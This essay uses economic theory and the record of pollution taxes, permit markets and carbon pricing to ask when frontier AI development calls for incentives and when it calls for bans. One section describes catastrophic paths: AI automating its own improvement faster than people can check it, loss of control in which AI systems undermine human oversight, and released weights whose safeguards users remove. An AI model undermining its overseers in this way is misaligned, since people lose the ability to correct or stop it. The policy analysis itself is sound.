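# Incentives or prohibition: what environmental policy teaches about avoiding catastrophic AI development

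## What do soft steering and hard bans mean, and why compare AI with pollution?

A government can try to reduce a dangerous activity by making it more expensive or by forbidding it. Soft steering uses taxes, tradable permits, liability, subsidies or disclosure rules to change what firms choose, while the activity stays legal. A hard ban makes the activity illegal, with penalties meant to stop it rather than put a price on it.

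Environmental policy has used both soft steering and hard bans. Governments tax emissions and run markets in permits to pollute, and under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, they ended production of most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Legislators are now turning to the same tools for AI. Faivre and Cen (2026) report in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres use. Other bills would prohibit superintelligence. Whether the environmental record can guide AI policy depends on whether an AI developer's situation is similar to a polluter's.

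### The factory and the AI developer

An externality is a harm or benefit to others that the person causing it does not pay for or get paid for. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, a primer for the International Monetary Fund, uses the traditional example of a factory with a smokestack. The owner counts direct costs of production, such as wages and fuel, but not the medical costs of people who breathe the smoke, the lower quality of life of the family downwind, or the trade that nearby hotels lose. Because his private costs are lower than the costs to society, he produces more than he would if he had to pay them all.

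Suppose the next tonne of output earns him $30 in profit and does $50 of damage to the neighbours. He makes it, and society as a whole is $20 worse off. In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou suggested taxing polluters by the amount of harm they do. A Pigouvian tax equals the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others, which here is $50. The owner would now lose $20 on that tonne, so he wouldn't make it. He would still make a tonne that earned him $80 from a customer who needed it badly, and he should, because the profit is greater than the damage. The tax office doesn't have to work out which tonnes are worth making.

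In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase raised the possibility that neighbours could pay a factory to make less smoke, which may work for one landlord and one chimney. According to Helbling, such a bargain needs clear property rights, low negotiating costs, and two sides who both know the facts. The atmosphere meets none of these conditions, because everyone alive has a stake in it. Risks from advanced AI affect just as many people.

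An AI company is in the factory's position when it is about to release a model that will earn a great deal of money but carries a small chance of disaster. Faivre and Cen list catastrophic risk among AI's possible externalities because the gains from the most advanced systems go to private firms, while the danger is spread over society and future generations.

Victims would sue the company, and its shares would collapse. But Friedman (2025), in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, points out that a firm's liability stops at what it can pay, and victims bear the rest of the loss. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay for all the harm it causes. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Suppose a release carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that size, and the company could pay out $500 billion before going bankrupt. The expected loss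 is $16 billion for the country but only $500 million for the company, about 3% as much. A release that earns $2 billion therefore looks excellent to the company, even though it looks reckless for the country unless the benefits to everyone else are very large.

Competition makes this worse. A company that slows down alone to run more tests loses customers and capital to rivals, so each may cut corners even if all of them would prefer a careful industry. Developers may also honestly disagree with the rest of society about the risks. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) presents an economic model in which developers are more optimistic about the risks than everyone else. Such a developer can care about everyone's welfare and still release too early.

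The comparison with pollution makes the case for regulating AI look stronger than it is in one respect, because new technology, unlike smoke, has benefits that its inventor does not collect. Others copy it, build on it and find uses for it. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, warn that if firms carry much of the downside of an invention while capturing only part of the upside, they will innovate too little. An AI developer's private calculations therefore leave out both costs and benefits to others. The pollution analogy gives a reason to distrust those calculations, but it does not establish that every kind of AI development is excessive. The case for intervention is strongest where the uncounted harm is much larger than the uncounted benefit.

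### From disclosure to prohibition

Governments have many options between leaving a firm alone and shutting it down. The instruments below are listed roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Instrument | What the law does | What the firm still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Makes the firm publish its risks, tests or accidents | How to act, so long as it reports |
| Subsidy | Pays for safer conduct or useful research | Whether to take the money |
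| Liability | Makes the firm pay damages after it causes harm | How much risk to run and which precautions to buy |
| Tax | Charges for each unit of the activity | How much to do at that price |
| Tradable permits (cap-and-trade) | Fixes the total number of permits and lets firms buy and sell them | How many permits to use, buy or sell |
| Licence | Forbids the activity until a regulator approves it | Whether to apply and how to meet the conditions |
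| Phase-out | Lowers a limit on a schedule until it reaches zero | How to use a shrinking allowance and what to replace the activity with |
| Ban | Forbids the activity | What to do instead |

The ranking is approximate, since a lenient licence can cost a firm less than a heavy tax. The main division is between licences and the milder measures, because a firm that is willing to pay can generally carry on under the milder measures, while a regulator who issues licences can refuse it whatever it would pay. A phase-out starts as an ordinary limit and ends as a ban, which gives firms time to find a substitute.

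Pigou's reasoning also supports subsidies when it is applied to benefits instead of harms. If research helps people who never pay for it, private firms will do too little of it, and the state can fund more. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, applies this to research on making AI safe. One laboratory's safety technique is useful to every other laboratory and hard to keep secret, so the laboratory that discovers it doesn't earn its full value. Prizes and grants could encourage more of this research.

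Taxes and liability both make harm expensive, but a firm pays a tax when it acts, whether or not anything goes wrong, and pays liability only after something does. A commentator for LawAI prefers liability for AI because it is very hard to measure in advance how much a laboratory's decision adds to the overall risk, whereas a court can often trace an injury to the system that caused it. That seems right for fraud, botched medical advice or a damaged computer network. It is much less convincing for a disaster that would bankrupt the company responsible, because Friedman's ceiling on what a firm can pay applies in full.

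A tax lets a firm choose how to respond. Faivre and Cen describe three options: the firm can do less of the taxed activity, switch to something less harmful, or pass the cost on to customers, who may then buy less. It can also treat the tax as a fee and continue as before, as long as the activity stays profitable. This is acceptable for an ordinary pollutant, because the tax was meant to allow the tonne that earned $80.

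Licensing takes that freedom away and gives the regulator a chance to learn about a product before its wider release. In the scheme that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, the regulator either allows a product's release or requires a trial with a limited group of users, then uses the results to decide whether to permit a wider release or withdraw the product. They see a voluntary version of this in Project Glasswing, the AI company Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model, announced in April 2026. Such trials are valuable when the risks are uncertain and deployment is reversible. If the trial itself could do the damage, or if nobody can recall the product, a later decision to withdraw it would do little good.

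Bans also have a problem, because legislators have to know what to ban. Bryan and Teodoridis observe that the first draft of the European Union's AI Act, in early 2021, ran to more than 100 pages but never used the term "large language model", the technology behind the chatbots that dominated the debate three years later. They would reserve advance restrictions for specific, foreseeable and preventable harms and leave the rest mostly to liability. That rule is sensible when a mistake costs money, but less reassuring when an unforeseen harm can't be repaired.

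### When a tax does the work of a ban

A ban is a limit set at zero, and a high enough tax can also reduce an activity to zero. If a factory could earn at most $200 on any tonne it made, a tax of $250 a tonne would close it as surely as a ban would. *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* (Avi-Yonah, 2025) concludes that an ideal regulatory tax raises no revenue, because the behaviour it targets has disappeared. Pigou's approach, which sets the tax equal to the harm, can have the same result. It stops an activity if every unit does more harm than anyone could gain from it.

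So a heavy enough tax stops an activity just as a ban does, as long as both are enforced and the activity doesn't become more profitable. If the price of the factory's product rises and a tonne now earns $300, the owner can pay the $250 tax and legally restart the furnaces. Under a ban, restarting them would still be illegal, though the higher price would give him more reason to cheat. This difference matters for AI because the potential gains are so large and hard to estimate. Friedman mentions a dominant market share, better access to capital and even geopolitical leverage. To stop an activity with a tax, a regulator has to guess correctly what it is worth to the firm that values it most, and keep doing so as that value changes. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman published a formula for choosing between a price and a limit when such guesses may be wrong.

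Prohibitions can also fail to end the activity they ban. The United States once banned the manufacture and sale of alcohol by constitutional amendment, then needed another amendment to repeal the ban. Avi-Yonah takes this as evidence that a relatively heavy tax is a better way to discourage drinking.

### The AI activities at issue

The serious proposals in this debate concern a small number of very capable AI systems, and almost nobody wants to prohibit AI in general.

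A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at the time, so a model can leave the frontier when others overtake it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a meeting of researchers, companies and governments, puts the best freely downloadable models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier.

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to create a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. It appeals to regulators because they can set a threshold before anyone knows what the finished model can do. But it is an imperfect measure of danger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of the science, developers can now also improve performance by using more computation while a model is answering a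 question, and a limit on training alone would miss that.

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. Some bills define it more broadly and would therefore forbid much more.

A catastrophic development path is a way of building or releasing such systems that could cause enormous, irreversible damage. People who use the phrase usually mean one of the following.

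One is AI that automates its own improvement faster than people can check the results. The *Technical primer*, published in November 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that AI agents already write and run code and carry out experiments for the companies that build them. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Better AI does more research, and the research produces better AI. If this loop ran without any need for human intervention, it would be what the field calls recursive self-improvement. AISI is concerned that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone can measure them, assess the risks or test safeguards, although it also sees reasons why progress might slow.

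There is some evidence of acceleration. The blogger invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, reports a finding by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, that the rate of research progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled since October 2025, mostly because of the company's own use of AI. He adds that Anthropic kept important data out of the published report and had an interest in looking fast because it was about to sell shares to the public. Doubling the rate of progress under human direction is also far from a closed loop. Still, Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that such a loop might bring great benefits for science and medicine, along with a higher risk of humans losing control.

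Loss of control is a danger in its own right, however the system came about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A system would need the ability to undermine human oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about the odds. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of AI causing an extinction-level event at 5%. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, finds only weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios but supports continued monitoring. Neither source settles the question, because the survey collected opinions and evidence about existing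 systems is a limited guide to future ones.

The third path is the irreversible release of dangerous capabilities, which could happen even if AI systems never have goals of their own. Training produces a long list of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Once a developer posts the weights online, it cannot get them back. The Singapore group warns that the risks then spread across borders irreversibly, and that users can remove the built-in safeguards fairly easily. Even a substantial tax on the release would not remove the copies people had already downloaded. Faivre and Cen suggest that where harm is hard to reverse, any charge should fall early, on production rather than later use.

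When a government sets a river-pollution tax too low, the water gets dirtier for a year or two, officials notice, and they raise the tax. Soft steering is appealing largely because it lets governments correct mistakes like this. An AI developer on a path to catastrophe might not leave time for a correction. When is it enough to change developers' incentives, and when must the activity itself stop?

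## When does economic theory favour a price over a limit?

Economists have long tended to favour prices. Oates and Baumol (1975), in *The Instruments for Environmental Policy*, called the case for relying heavily on pollution charges very compelling, at least in principle. That case starts with Pigou's idea of charging polluters for the harm they do. In *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, Pigou applied the same reasoning to much more than factory smoke. He argued that distillers sell too much because other people pay for the police and prisons that drinking makes necessary, and his examples of taxes included those on alcohol and petrol.

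He expected governments to need direct control as well as prices where many people's activities affect one another in complicated ways. His example was town planning, since builders who each follow their own interests will not produce a well-planned town.

### What a regulator has to know

The usual practical argument for a tax is that setting one takes less information. In *Toward a Pigouvian State*, a 2015 law review article, Masur and Posner argue that a regulator needs to know only the harm to set a Pigouvian tax. A regulator deciding whether to order a firm to install scrubbers has to estimate both the harm and the cost of the equipment, and she can't estimate the cost of equipment that nobody has invented yet. Masur and Posner admit that the harm is itself hard to value.

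Weitzman had already rejected this argument in *Prices vs. Quantities*, the 1974 paper that contains his formula. He thought that finding the right price takes exactly the same information as finding the right quantity. He also pointed out that large companies can use internal prices to run their divisions but almost never do. Ford and General Motors had tried it on a small scale and gone back to ordinary planning.

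The disagreement mostly depends on whether the harm per tonne is constant. If every tonne does $100 of harm however many tonnes there are, the regulator can set the tax at $100 without knowing what clean-up costs the factories. But suppose the first few tonnes in a river do little harm and later ones kill the fish. The harm from one more tonne then depends on how much the factories are already discharging, which depends on their clean-up costs, so the regulator has to estimate those costs. She could in principle avoid this by publishing a schedule of charges that rises with total pollution. However, *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton, 2010) observes that governments rarely use the more sophisticated pricing schemes that economists have designed for regulators who know less than firms do.

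### Weitzman's formula

Weitzman therefore compared two simple instruments, a price and a quantity. The regulator must set one or the other before she knows what clean-up will cost, and can't change it for a while. A permit market sets a limit but also works through incentives, so this isn't quite the choice between incentives and prohibition.

If the regulator knew everything, it wouldn't matter whether she chose a tax or a limit. If a tax of $20 a tonne would lead factories to clean up ten tonnes, she could get the same result by ordering them to clean up ten tonnes. The two differ only when costs turn out higher or lower than she expected. A tax then keeps the cost of the last tonne cleaned up at $20 but changes the amount of clean-up, while a limit keeps the amount at ten tonnes but changes the cost of the last one.

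Economists usually show this with a diagram. The horizontal axis is the number of tonnes cleaned up, and the vertical axis is dollars per tonne. One line, the marginal cost, shows what each further tonne costs to clean up. It rises because factories clean up the easiest tonnes first. The other line, the marginal benefit, shows how much harm cleaning up each further tonne prevents. It falls because the worst of the pollution has already gone. The best amount of clean-up is where the lines cross, which the regulator expects to be at ten tonnes and $20 per tonne.

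If every tonne turns out to cost $2 more than she expected, the cost line moves up by $2 and crosses the benefit line at less than ten tonnes. An order to clean up ten tonnes would then require too much clean-up. A $20 tax would produce too little, because the factories would stop as soon as the next tonne cost them more than $20. Each mistake wastes an amount equal to the area of the triangle between the two lines, from the actual amount of clean-up to the best amount, so the better instrument is the one with the smaller triangle.

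If the benefit line is flat, the tax produces exactly the right amount, because each tonne still does $20 of harm. The limit is nearly right when the line is very steep, because the best amount then stays close to ten tonnes whatever happens to costs.

Weitzman turned this into a formula for the expected advantage of a price over a limit:

advantage = σ² × (C″ − |B″|) ÷ (2 × C″²)

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, C″ is the slope of the marginal cost line, and |B″| is the slope of the marginal benefit line, ignoring its minus sign. A positive answer favours the price. Suppose marginal cost is equally likely to be $2 a tonne above or below her estimate, so σ² is 4. Suppose also that each further tonne costs $2 more to clean up than the one before, so C″ is 2. The table shows what happens when costs are higher than she estimated.

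| | Benefit slope of 1 | Benefit slope of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Best amount of clean-up | 9.33 tonnes | 9.75 tonnes |
| Clean-up under the limit | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| Clean-up under the tax | 9 tonnes | 9 tonnes |
| Loss from the limit | $0.67 | $0.25 |
| Loss from the tax | $0.17 | $2.25 |
| Advantage of the tax | +$0.50 | −$2.00 |

When costs turn out low, the mistakes are in the opposite direction but cause equal losses, so the last row is also the expected advantage. The formula gives the same figures: 4 × (2 − 1) ÷ 8 = +0.5, and 4 × (2 − 6) ÷ 8 = −2.

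Which instrument is better depends only on which line is steeper. Greater uncertainty about costs increases the better instrument's advantage but doesn't change which one is better. Uncertainty about the harm doesn't affect the comparison, because a regulator who misjudges the harm will set the tax and the limit equally badly.

The case for a limit is stronger if clean-up becomes expensive just when pollution is most dangerous, because a tax would let factories clean up less at those times. AI may fit this pattern. A developer loses most by slowing down when a breakthrough looks close, which may also be when the danger is greatest.

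The possible gains and losses from choosing a tax are also lopsided. In the example, the tax can never beat the limit by more than $1, even if the benefit line is perfectly flat, while the limit's advantage is $9 at a benefit slope of 20 and keeps growing as the slope gets steeper. A nearly flat cost line also makes a tax risky, because a small error in the tax then produces a huge change in what firms do. Weitzman thought planners would often prefer limits for this reason, to protect against "very bad planning mistakes". His example was an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply the planes is inefficient, since some could do it more cheaply than others, but it is much better than offering a price per flight without knowing how many planes the airlines will supply.

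Prices have an advantage when there are many polluters with different costs. A single tax leads the factories that can clean up cheaply to make most of the cuts, whereas a separate order to each factory doesn't. Limits can gain most of this advantage if the government fixes total pollution and issues tradable permits, because factories with high costs can then buy permits from the others. The advantage also shrinks when all the firms use similar technology and face the same surprises, as is roughly true of the few companies that build frontier models.

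### Carbon dioxide

Climate change is the best-known application of the formula, which favours a tax in this case. The damage from carbon dioxide depends on how much has accumulated in the atmosphere. Pizer (1997), in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, put global emissions in 1995 at about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year, when the atmosphere already held 170 billion tonnes more than before industrialisation. One year's emissions barely change the total, so the last tonne of the year does about as much harm as the first, and the benefit line is almost flat.

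For 2010, Pizer estimated a benefit slope of 0.0012 and a cost slope of 5.4, with σ² at 270. With these values, Weitzman's formula gives the tax an advantage of about $25 billion, or $10 billion after discounting to 1995. When Pizer computed the result directly, without the formula's simplifications, the advantage was only about $2.2 billion. The formula correctly favoured the tax but overstated its advantage more than fourfold. Over the whole simulation, which ran to 2245, the best tax produced a net gain of $337 billion and the best permit system $69 billion.

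### What a threshold changes

A catastrophic threshold is a level of activity beyond which damage suddenly becomes severe and perhaps irreversible. Suppose a lake can take 100 tonnes of waste a year, and the next tonne kills everything in it, at a cost of $1 billion. Cutting waste from 101 tonnes to 100 prevents $1 billion of harm, while cutting it from 99 to 98 prevents none. The benefit line is almost vertical at the threshold, so a limit is much better than a price. A regulator who enforces a limit of 95 tonnes saves the lake. If she instead sets a tax that she expects to bring waste down to 95 tonnes, and clean-up turns out to be more expensive than she thought, waste may end up at 105 tonnes, which would kill the lake.

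All of this depends on knowing where the threshold is. Suppose the fatal tonne is equally likely to be any one from the 51st to the 150th. Each of those tonnes then has a 1% chance of killing the lake, so each does $10 million of expected harm. The benefit line is now flat instead of having a cliff, so the formula favours a tax again. A tax of $10 million a tonne ensures that factories risk the lake only when emitting a tonne is worth more than that to them, but it doesn't guarantee that the lake survives.

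A limit at the edge of the known safe range can still be the right choice when the possible loss is big enough, even if nobody knows where the real danger begins. In this example, the first 50 tonnes are safe, and expected harm jumps from nothing to $10 million at the 51st. If no tonne is worth anywhere near $10 million to a factory, the best policy is to stop at 50, and a limit achieves this however much clean-up costs.

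Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, tested the argument about thresholds in a model of the world economy and climate. In one version, damage rose gradually with temperature, and the best tax gained $138 billion while the best permit system gained $20 billion. In another, warming of less than 3°C did almost no harm and warming of more than 4°C destroyed the economy. Permits did better in that version, as Weitzman's reasoning would suggest, but only by a little over $600 billion, less than 2% of the more than $34 trillion that either policy gained. Across all the versions Pizer tried, permits did better than the tax only when damage was so steep that 6°C of warming would cost almost half of world output, and never by more than 10%.

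The difference is small for two reasons. First, preventing a catastrophe is worth so much that doing it inefficiently hardly matters. Second, the permits controlled emissions, while the threshold was a temperature. Nobody knows exactly how much warming a tonne of carbon causes, so the regulator has to set a limit low enough for the worst case, which usually turns out stricter than necessary. A ceiling on training compute would have the same weakness.

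Pizer's results are better evidence that the policy has to be strict than that the choice of instrument doesn't matter. The tax that prevented catastrophe in his model had to rise above $500 per tonne of carbon by 2060, compared with $30 when damage was gradual. His conclusion that a tax is never a bad choice is a little generous to taxes. He could find a tax high enough to work in every future he simulated because he simulated a finite number of them, and he acknowledged that such a tax might not exist in reality.

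### Combining a price with a limit

Governments can combine a price with a limit. Roberts and Spence proposed one way to do this in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (1976), and Pizer tested it in his 1997 model. The government issues a fixed number of tradable permits and promises to sell more at a set trigger price. While permits trade below that price, the system works as a limit. Once the market price reaches the trigger, firms buy extra permits from the government, and the system works as a tax.

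A well-designed hybrid can't do worse than a tax or a limit alone, because the government can always set the trigger price and the limit so that it works like either one. In Pizer's simulations, the best hybrid was only slightly better than the best tax, but adding a trigger price helped far more when the limit was badly chosen. Holding emissions at their 1990 level with ordinary permits produced an expected loss of more than $3.3 trillion, because meeting the target would be extremely expensive if the economy grew quickly. Adding a trigger price of $100 per tonne cut the expected loss to $287 billion, and a trigger price of $50 turned it into a net gain of $146 billion.

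This safety valve is dangerous when there is a catastrophic threshold, because it allows more pollution exactly when the pressure to pollute is highest. Murray, Newell and Pizer proposed limiting the extra permits to a fixed number, which they called an allowance reserve. If the lake is safe up to 50 tonnes, the government could issue 40 permits and hold 10 more to sell at the trigger price. Firms would get some relief from high costs, and the total would still never exceed 50 tonnes.

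### When the possible loss has no obvious ceiling

These calculations all quantify the catastrophe. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, questioned whether economists can do that reliably.

An expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. When the possible losses keep getting larger, that sum is finite only if the probabilities fall faster than the losses grow. Suppose there is a 1-in-100 chance of losing $1 trillion, a 1-in-200 chance of losing $2 trillion, a 1-in-400 chance of losing $4 trillion, and so on. Each possibility adds $10 billion, so the sum grows forever. If each probability were a quarter of the one before instead of half, each possibility would add half as much as the one before, and the total would be $20 billion.

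Weitzman defines a probability distribution as fat-tailed if the chance of outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially as they become more extreme. He argued that unprecedented risks tend to have fat tails because we can learn so little from experience about events far outside it. In his model, people value each remaining unit of consumption more and more as their consumption collapses. Together these assumptions make the expected loss infinite unless the economist imposes a ceiling. Weitzman's ceiling was something like a price on the survival of civilisation. Nobody knows that price, and the results depend heavily on it.

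For climate change, he combined 22 scientific studies and added a rough allowance for greenhouse gases escaping from thawing soils. He estimated about a 5% chance that temperatures would eventually rise by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures unbelievably crude.

William Nordhaus, the economist whose climate model Pizer had adapted, disagreed with what became known as the dismal theorem. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that Weitzman made an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions. But he found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and doesn't apply to many kinds of uncertainty. He also objected to how Weitzman combined the 22 studies and to the assumption about how people value consumption as it collapses.

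Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied that he cared much more about the basic idea than the particular mathematics. He would still find the chance of warming above 10°C alarming if it were 2% instead of 5%. Nordhaus's own models used the same assumption about consumption, so if it gave absurd results in extreme cases, those models were unreliable there too. Weitzman added that economists usually estimate the damage from extreme warming by extending a curve fitted to mild warming, but many curves fit the mild cases equally well and give very different estimates for the extreme ones.

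Nordhaus is right that the infinite loss depends on special assumptions, since humanity can't lose more than everything it has. But Weitzman's practical point still holds if the maximum loss is very large, because the answer still depends mostly on that maximum and on guesses about the tail.

This is a problem for a Pigouvian tax, which was attractive because the regulator only had to know the harm. If the expected harm from one more tonne is $100 under one plausible ceiling and $10,000 under another, she has no good way to set the charge. She can't calculate the ideal limit either, but she can base one on experience. Weitzman noted that for 800,000 years before industrialisation, carbon dioxide stayed between roughly 180 and 280 parts per million. The standard economic analysis nevertheless recommended letting greenhouse gases rise to the equivalent of almost 700. The regulator could set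 a limit close to the historical range without estimating what civilisation is worth.

The same reasoning could justify banning almost any new activity, since all of them take us outside past experience. It is convincing only where someone can describe how the disaster would happen. Weitzman could do this for the climate, because warming may release methane from frozen ground and the sea floor, which would cause more warming.

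### What the theory takes for granted

In Weitzman's model the regulator can measure what firms do. He warned that this isn't always possible, and gave the example of pollution seeping from open-pit mines. Regulators can't meter this pollution, so they can't tax it accurately, but an inspector can easily check whether a mine has installed the required equipment. In such cases a rule is more practical than a tax, whatever the slopes of the cost and benefit curves.

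The model also assumes that firms respond predictably to costs. A tax produces the right amount of clean-up only if managers keep cleaning up until the next tonne would cost more than the tax. For limits, the model makes the even stronger assumption that firms obey them exactly. If the fine for exceeding a limit is $10 million and inspectors catch one offender in ten, the expected fine is $1 million. A firm that cares only about money will exceed the limit whenever it gains more than that, so the limit acts as a price much lower than the government intended.

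Finally, the choice between a tax and a limit matters only if the regulator sticks with it for some time. Weitzman acknowledged that his comparison would be irrelevant if she could revise either one continuously and firms adjusted immediately. The prospect of revision can also weaken a limit. Pizer pointed out that governments would probably relax a climate target that became extremely expensive. Firms that expect this have a reason to make their costs look high, and may put off research that would lower them.

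## How well have pollution taxes and permit markets worked?

In the best-known test of a pollution market, US power stations traded permits to emit sulphur dioxide, the gas from burning coal that causes most acid rain. Dozens of countries, states and cities have since put a price on carbon dioxide. Both policies have run long enough to compare their results with the theory.

### Sulphur dioxide in the United States

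In 1990 Congress set out to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. As Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) describe in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, the government gave power stations a fixed number of allowances, each good for one ton of emissions. A plant that emitted less than its allocation could sell the spare allowances or bank them for later years, while one that emitted more had to buy allowances or pay a fine of $2,000 a ton. The rules applied to the 263 dirtiest coal-fired generating units from 1995 and to about 3,200 units from 2000, with a cap of 8.95 million tons a year.

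Suppose one plant can remove a ton for $100 and another for $500. If allowances cost $300, the first plant removes an extra ton and sells the allowance to the second. Each is $200 better off than it would be without the trade, and total emissions are the same.

Power stations emitted 15.9 million tons in 1990 and 10.2 million in 2004, a fall of 36%, although they generated 25% more electricity from coal. Emissions fell to the cap in 2007 and reached 5.1 million tons in 2010. Almost every plant complied. Cheating made little sense because monitors measured emissions continuously and the fine exceeded even the peak price of an allowance.

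Schmalensee and Stavins put the savings from the permit market at 15% to 90%, compared with rules specifying how plants must clean up. The range is wide because researchers compared the market with different hypothetical rules and looked at different years.

Cheaper rail freight accounted for about a third of the early cuts in emissions, and the allowance programme accounted for the other two-thirds. The government stopped setting railway freight rates around 1980, and by 1993 the cost of moving low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest had fallen by more than half. Emissions were already falling before trading began, and many plants would have switched to this coal even without trading. Still, a rule that made every plant install scrubbers might have stopped plants from taking advantage of the cheaper coal.

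The programme also showed how badly experts can misjudge a harm. Some studies in 1990 predicted that its benefits would roughly equal its costs. Later estimates put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year and the costs at $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95% of the benefit came from people breathing fewer fine particles, which the programme's designers had not anticipated. Forests and lakes, which Congress had meant to protect, recovered much more slowly than scientists had expected. A Pigouvian tax based on the 1990 estimates of harm would have been far too low.

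The cap was too loose for the same reason, and the law gave the Environmental Protection Agency no power to tighten it. In 2005 the agency tried to tighten it with a separate rule, which would have made plants in many eastern states hand over three allowances per ton instead of one. Allowance prices had been stable for the first decade, but they rose above $1,200 that year, partly because of the rule and partly because hurricanes and damaged railway lines had disrupted fuel supplies.

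North Carolina and other states sued, arguing that the law required each state to stop its plants from polluting a neighbour's air, which unlimited trading between states couldn't guarantee. On 11 July 2008 a federal court struck down the rule, and the allowance price fell from $315 to $115 in a day. The agency's replacement gave each state its own cap and allowed little trade across state lines. By 2012 allowances were selling at auction for 56 cents.

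This collapse didn't bring the pollution back. Plants in states with strict caps had to cut emissions however cheap a national allowance was, so hardly anyone needed to buy one. But the country lost a cheap way of deciding which plants should make the cuts. Investors also learned that a court or an agency could wipe out the value of their allowances, which may make them more cautious about the next such market.

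### What carbon prices have cut

Carbon dioxide is a harder test, because it comes from almost every part of the economy and power stations can't remove most of it by buying different coal. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) searched 16,748 articles for studies that measured how emissions changed after a government introduced a carbon price. It found 80, which covered 21 carbon taxes and permit markets. Each study compared actual emissions with an estimate of what they would have been without the price, usually based on similar places or firms that didn't face one.

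Across the 21 schemes, emissions were on average 10.4% lower than they would otherwise have been. The reduction was statistically significant in 17 of them, where it ranged from 5% to 21%.

Academic journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which pushes such averages up. To correct for this, Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues recalculated the average using only the estimates with enough statistical power to detect a realistic effect, about 30% of the total. The average reduction fell to 6.8%, with a margin of error of a little over one percentage point. This figure is probably more accurate. It is still modest, but well above the 0% to 2% that a widely cited earlier review suggested.

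The schemes with the highest prices did not make the biggest cuts. The figures below are from before the correction for publication bias.

| Scheme | Average price per tonne | Estimated cut |
|---|---|---|
| Power stations in 11 northeastern US states | $3 | 21% |
| Eight pilot markets in China | Under $8 | 13.1% |
| European Union market | $20 | 7.3% |
| British Columbia's carbon tax | $18 | 5.4% |

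The price still matters. Cutting a tonne of emissions is probably cheaper in China than in Europe, so a low price can achieve more there. The American scheme began at about the time the shale boom made natural gas cheap, giving power companies an easy alternative to coal. A new carbon price can also signal that stricter policies are coming. Within a single country, higher prices do reduce emissions. Earlier reviews of fuel prices found that a 1% increase cuts fuel use by 0.31% to 0.85% in the long run.

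Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues judged that 46% of the studies had a medium or high risk of bias, but excluding these barely changed the average effect. More than 50 of the world's carbon pricing schemes had never been evaluated. Fewer than ten studies looked at schemes with an average price above $30 a tonne, so there is little evidence about the much higher prices that economists recommend when a catastrophe is possible.

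It is also hard to separate the effect of a carbon price from the effects of everything else a government does at the same time. In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) tried to get around this by starting with emissions rather than with a particular policy. They used a statistical method to look for sudden drops in emissions from buildings, electricity, industry and transport in 41 countries, then checked which policies governments had introduced or tightened at about that time.

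A study of about 1,500 climate policies found only 69 large drops in emissions, which averaged 19.4%. It matched 63 of these to at least one policy, and 70% of the matched drops coincided with two or more. In Britain, emissions from electricity fell sharply in 2015 and 2016, after the government set a minimum carbon price for power companies in 2013. Earlier researchers attributed most of the fall to that price, but the government had also subsidised renewable energy, tightened air pollution standards and announced that it would close all coal-fired power stations.

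Taxation, which in this study includes permit markets, was the only type of policy that worked about as well alone as in combination in every sector. Bans worked better when combined with other measures. In buildings, bans and phase-outs, such as those on fossil-fuel heating, came with an emissions drop of about 32% in combination but only about 13% alone. A ban on new boilers doesn't affect those already installed, but a fuel tax gives their owners a reason to use them less.

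The policies not counted as successes may still have reduced emissions. The method could only detect drops of at least 4.5% to 13%, depending on the sector and group of countries, so it could easily miss a carbon price with the average effect that Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found. Michael Grubb, a climate policy researcher at University College London, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of 1,500 climate policies* that many small measures can add up and reinforce one another.

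The matching is also less precise than it looks. With 1,500 policies spread over 41 countries, four sectors and 25 years, the average government introduced or tightened one in each sector about every three years, so some would have come close in time to a drop in emissions by chance. The study is good evidence that large cuts usually happen when governments use several policies at once, but weaker evidence about which policies caused them.

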